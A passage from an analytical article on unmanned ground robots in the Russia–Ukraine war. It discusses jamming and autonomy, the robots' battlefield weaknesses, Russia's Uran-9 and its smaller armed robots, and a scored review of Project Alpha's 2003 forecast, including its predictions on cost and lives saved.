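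Jamming creates less pressure to automate firing than to automate steering. A supply robot that can drive itself can finish its trip after losing its link. A gun robot could also drive itself home, but it could fire only if software made the decision. An explosive robot is an intermediate case. Its operator could choose a bunker as the target, and the robot could drive there without a link and blow up, but nobody would be able to see a cardboard surrender sign raised above the trench at the last moment. There is no clear report of Ukraine doing this. 24 Kanal says the robots dropped behind Russian lines moved "autonomously", but Zinkevych's operators called those missions a "safari" and talked of "just driving around", which suggests that people were steering.

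Software would not fix the robots' other weaknesses. Soldiers can climb, jump and wade through places that stop wheels and tracks. Batteries and ammunition run out quickly, and a robot moving slowly over open ground is an easy target for drones. Varenikova reported that most robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. Supply robots can last longer; one made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving. Engineers are trying to protect robots with nets, smoke and guns that shoot at drones, but Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Robots Are Already Taking Down Russian FPV Drones* describes most of these defenses as experimental or little used.

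### Russian armed robots

Russia's 2018 test of a large armed robot in Syria went badly. The robot, Uran-9, was a tracked vehicle weighing about ten tons, with a 30-millimeter cannon and anti-tank missiles. At a Russian military conference that June, a researcher reported that operators could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away among low buildings, instead of the planned several kilometers. They lost contact 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Uran-9 also could not fire accurately while moving. SWORDS had radio problems too, but it weighed far less and was less expensive to lose.

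Russian forces in Ukraine have used smaller machines. In March 2024, they sent tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers to support an assault near Avdiivka, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. They later introduced other types, including Kurier and Impuls. Russian engineers are also developing ground robots to carry and launch small explosive drones, according to the Lowy Institute. Focus found no confirmed case of a Russian attack using dozens of armed ground robots at once.

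The number of Russian robots is uncertain, and Ukraine's figures for those it has hit contradict each other. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports one Ukrainian count of more than 4,000 for 2026 alone, but the General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213 on November 23. The first count may be higher because it includes robots that Ukraine damaged but did not destroy, or hit more than once. Ukraine claims that these losses force Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs, so many of the lost robots were presumably carrying supplies.

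### Project Alpha's forecast, point by point

In 2003 Project Alpha predicted that autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield "by as early as 2025". The group worded this cautiously and gave no number that would count as the norm. It was thinking of US forces, so Ukraine is an easier test for the prediction to pass.

| Subject | What Project Alpha expected | What happened in Ukraine | Verdict |
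|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Robots are common by 2025 | Robot attacks were still rare in early 2025; almost every brigade had robots in 2026 | Nearly right, about a year early |
| Networking | Robots share out a mission among themselves | Operators share video, but each usually steers one machine | Wrong so far |
| Armament | Robots both support soldiers and fight | Robots do both, but mostly support | Right about the range of jobs |
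| Autonomy | Robots carry out broad orders under supervision | People steer most robots and fire the guns; self-driving is on trial | Wrong so far |
| Cost | Robots are cheap enough to lose | Many cost $10,000 to $30,000 | Right |
| Lives saved | Robots take soldiers' places in danger | They do so thousands of times a month | Right, but nobody knows how many lives |

Whether Johnson was right about numbers depends on his broad definition of a "combatant", which included supply carriers and ambulances. Armed robots alone are still the exception in late 2026. He also ranked long-lasting power first among the technical problems, and Ukrainian crews who never have enough battery charge would probably agree.

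Project Alpha's biggest mistake was to expect large numbers and autonomy to arrive together. Ukraine got large numbers of robots by building simple machines and assigning people to drive them. In its analysis, RAND expects support to remain the robots' most important role for the foreseeable future, and notes that remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. Remote operation does move people out of danger, which matters more to a country short of infantry.

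Johnson was closer to right about cost than the Pentagon's programs were. Losing 30 fully equipped Gladiators would have cost $12 million. At $10,000 to $30,000 each, the 28 robots near Lyman would have cost $280,000 to $840,000. An army can afford such a loss fairly often, but not daily. A Ukrainian platoon commander quoted by UNIAN was already worried about the expense of losing three or four robots in a week.

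NC13 advertises 6,000 lives saved, but Zinkevych explained that this is the number of people whom robots replaced. Attacking a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and his unit sends two explosive robots instead. Zelensky's figure of 22,000 lives saved over three months was the number of robot missions. Estimating the lives saved would require multiplying the number of soldiers replaced by the chance that each would have died. NC13's 6,000 replacements would amount to 300 lives if that chance was one in 20, and 60 if it was one in 100. Even these estimates may be too high, because commanders might have canceled the most dangerous missions rather than send soldiers.

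Johnson also expected robots to take over some jobs from soldiers without removing soldiers from the battlefield, and the Ukrainian evidence supports him on this. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist quoted by RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold territory alone, much like tanks without infantry. The robot at the crossroads is the best counterexample, but it had human drone crews keeping watch for it, mechanics four kilometers behind the front and somewhere to hide at night. According to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, Biletskyi's corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, which would still leave about two-thirds of them at the front.
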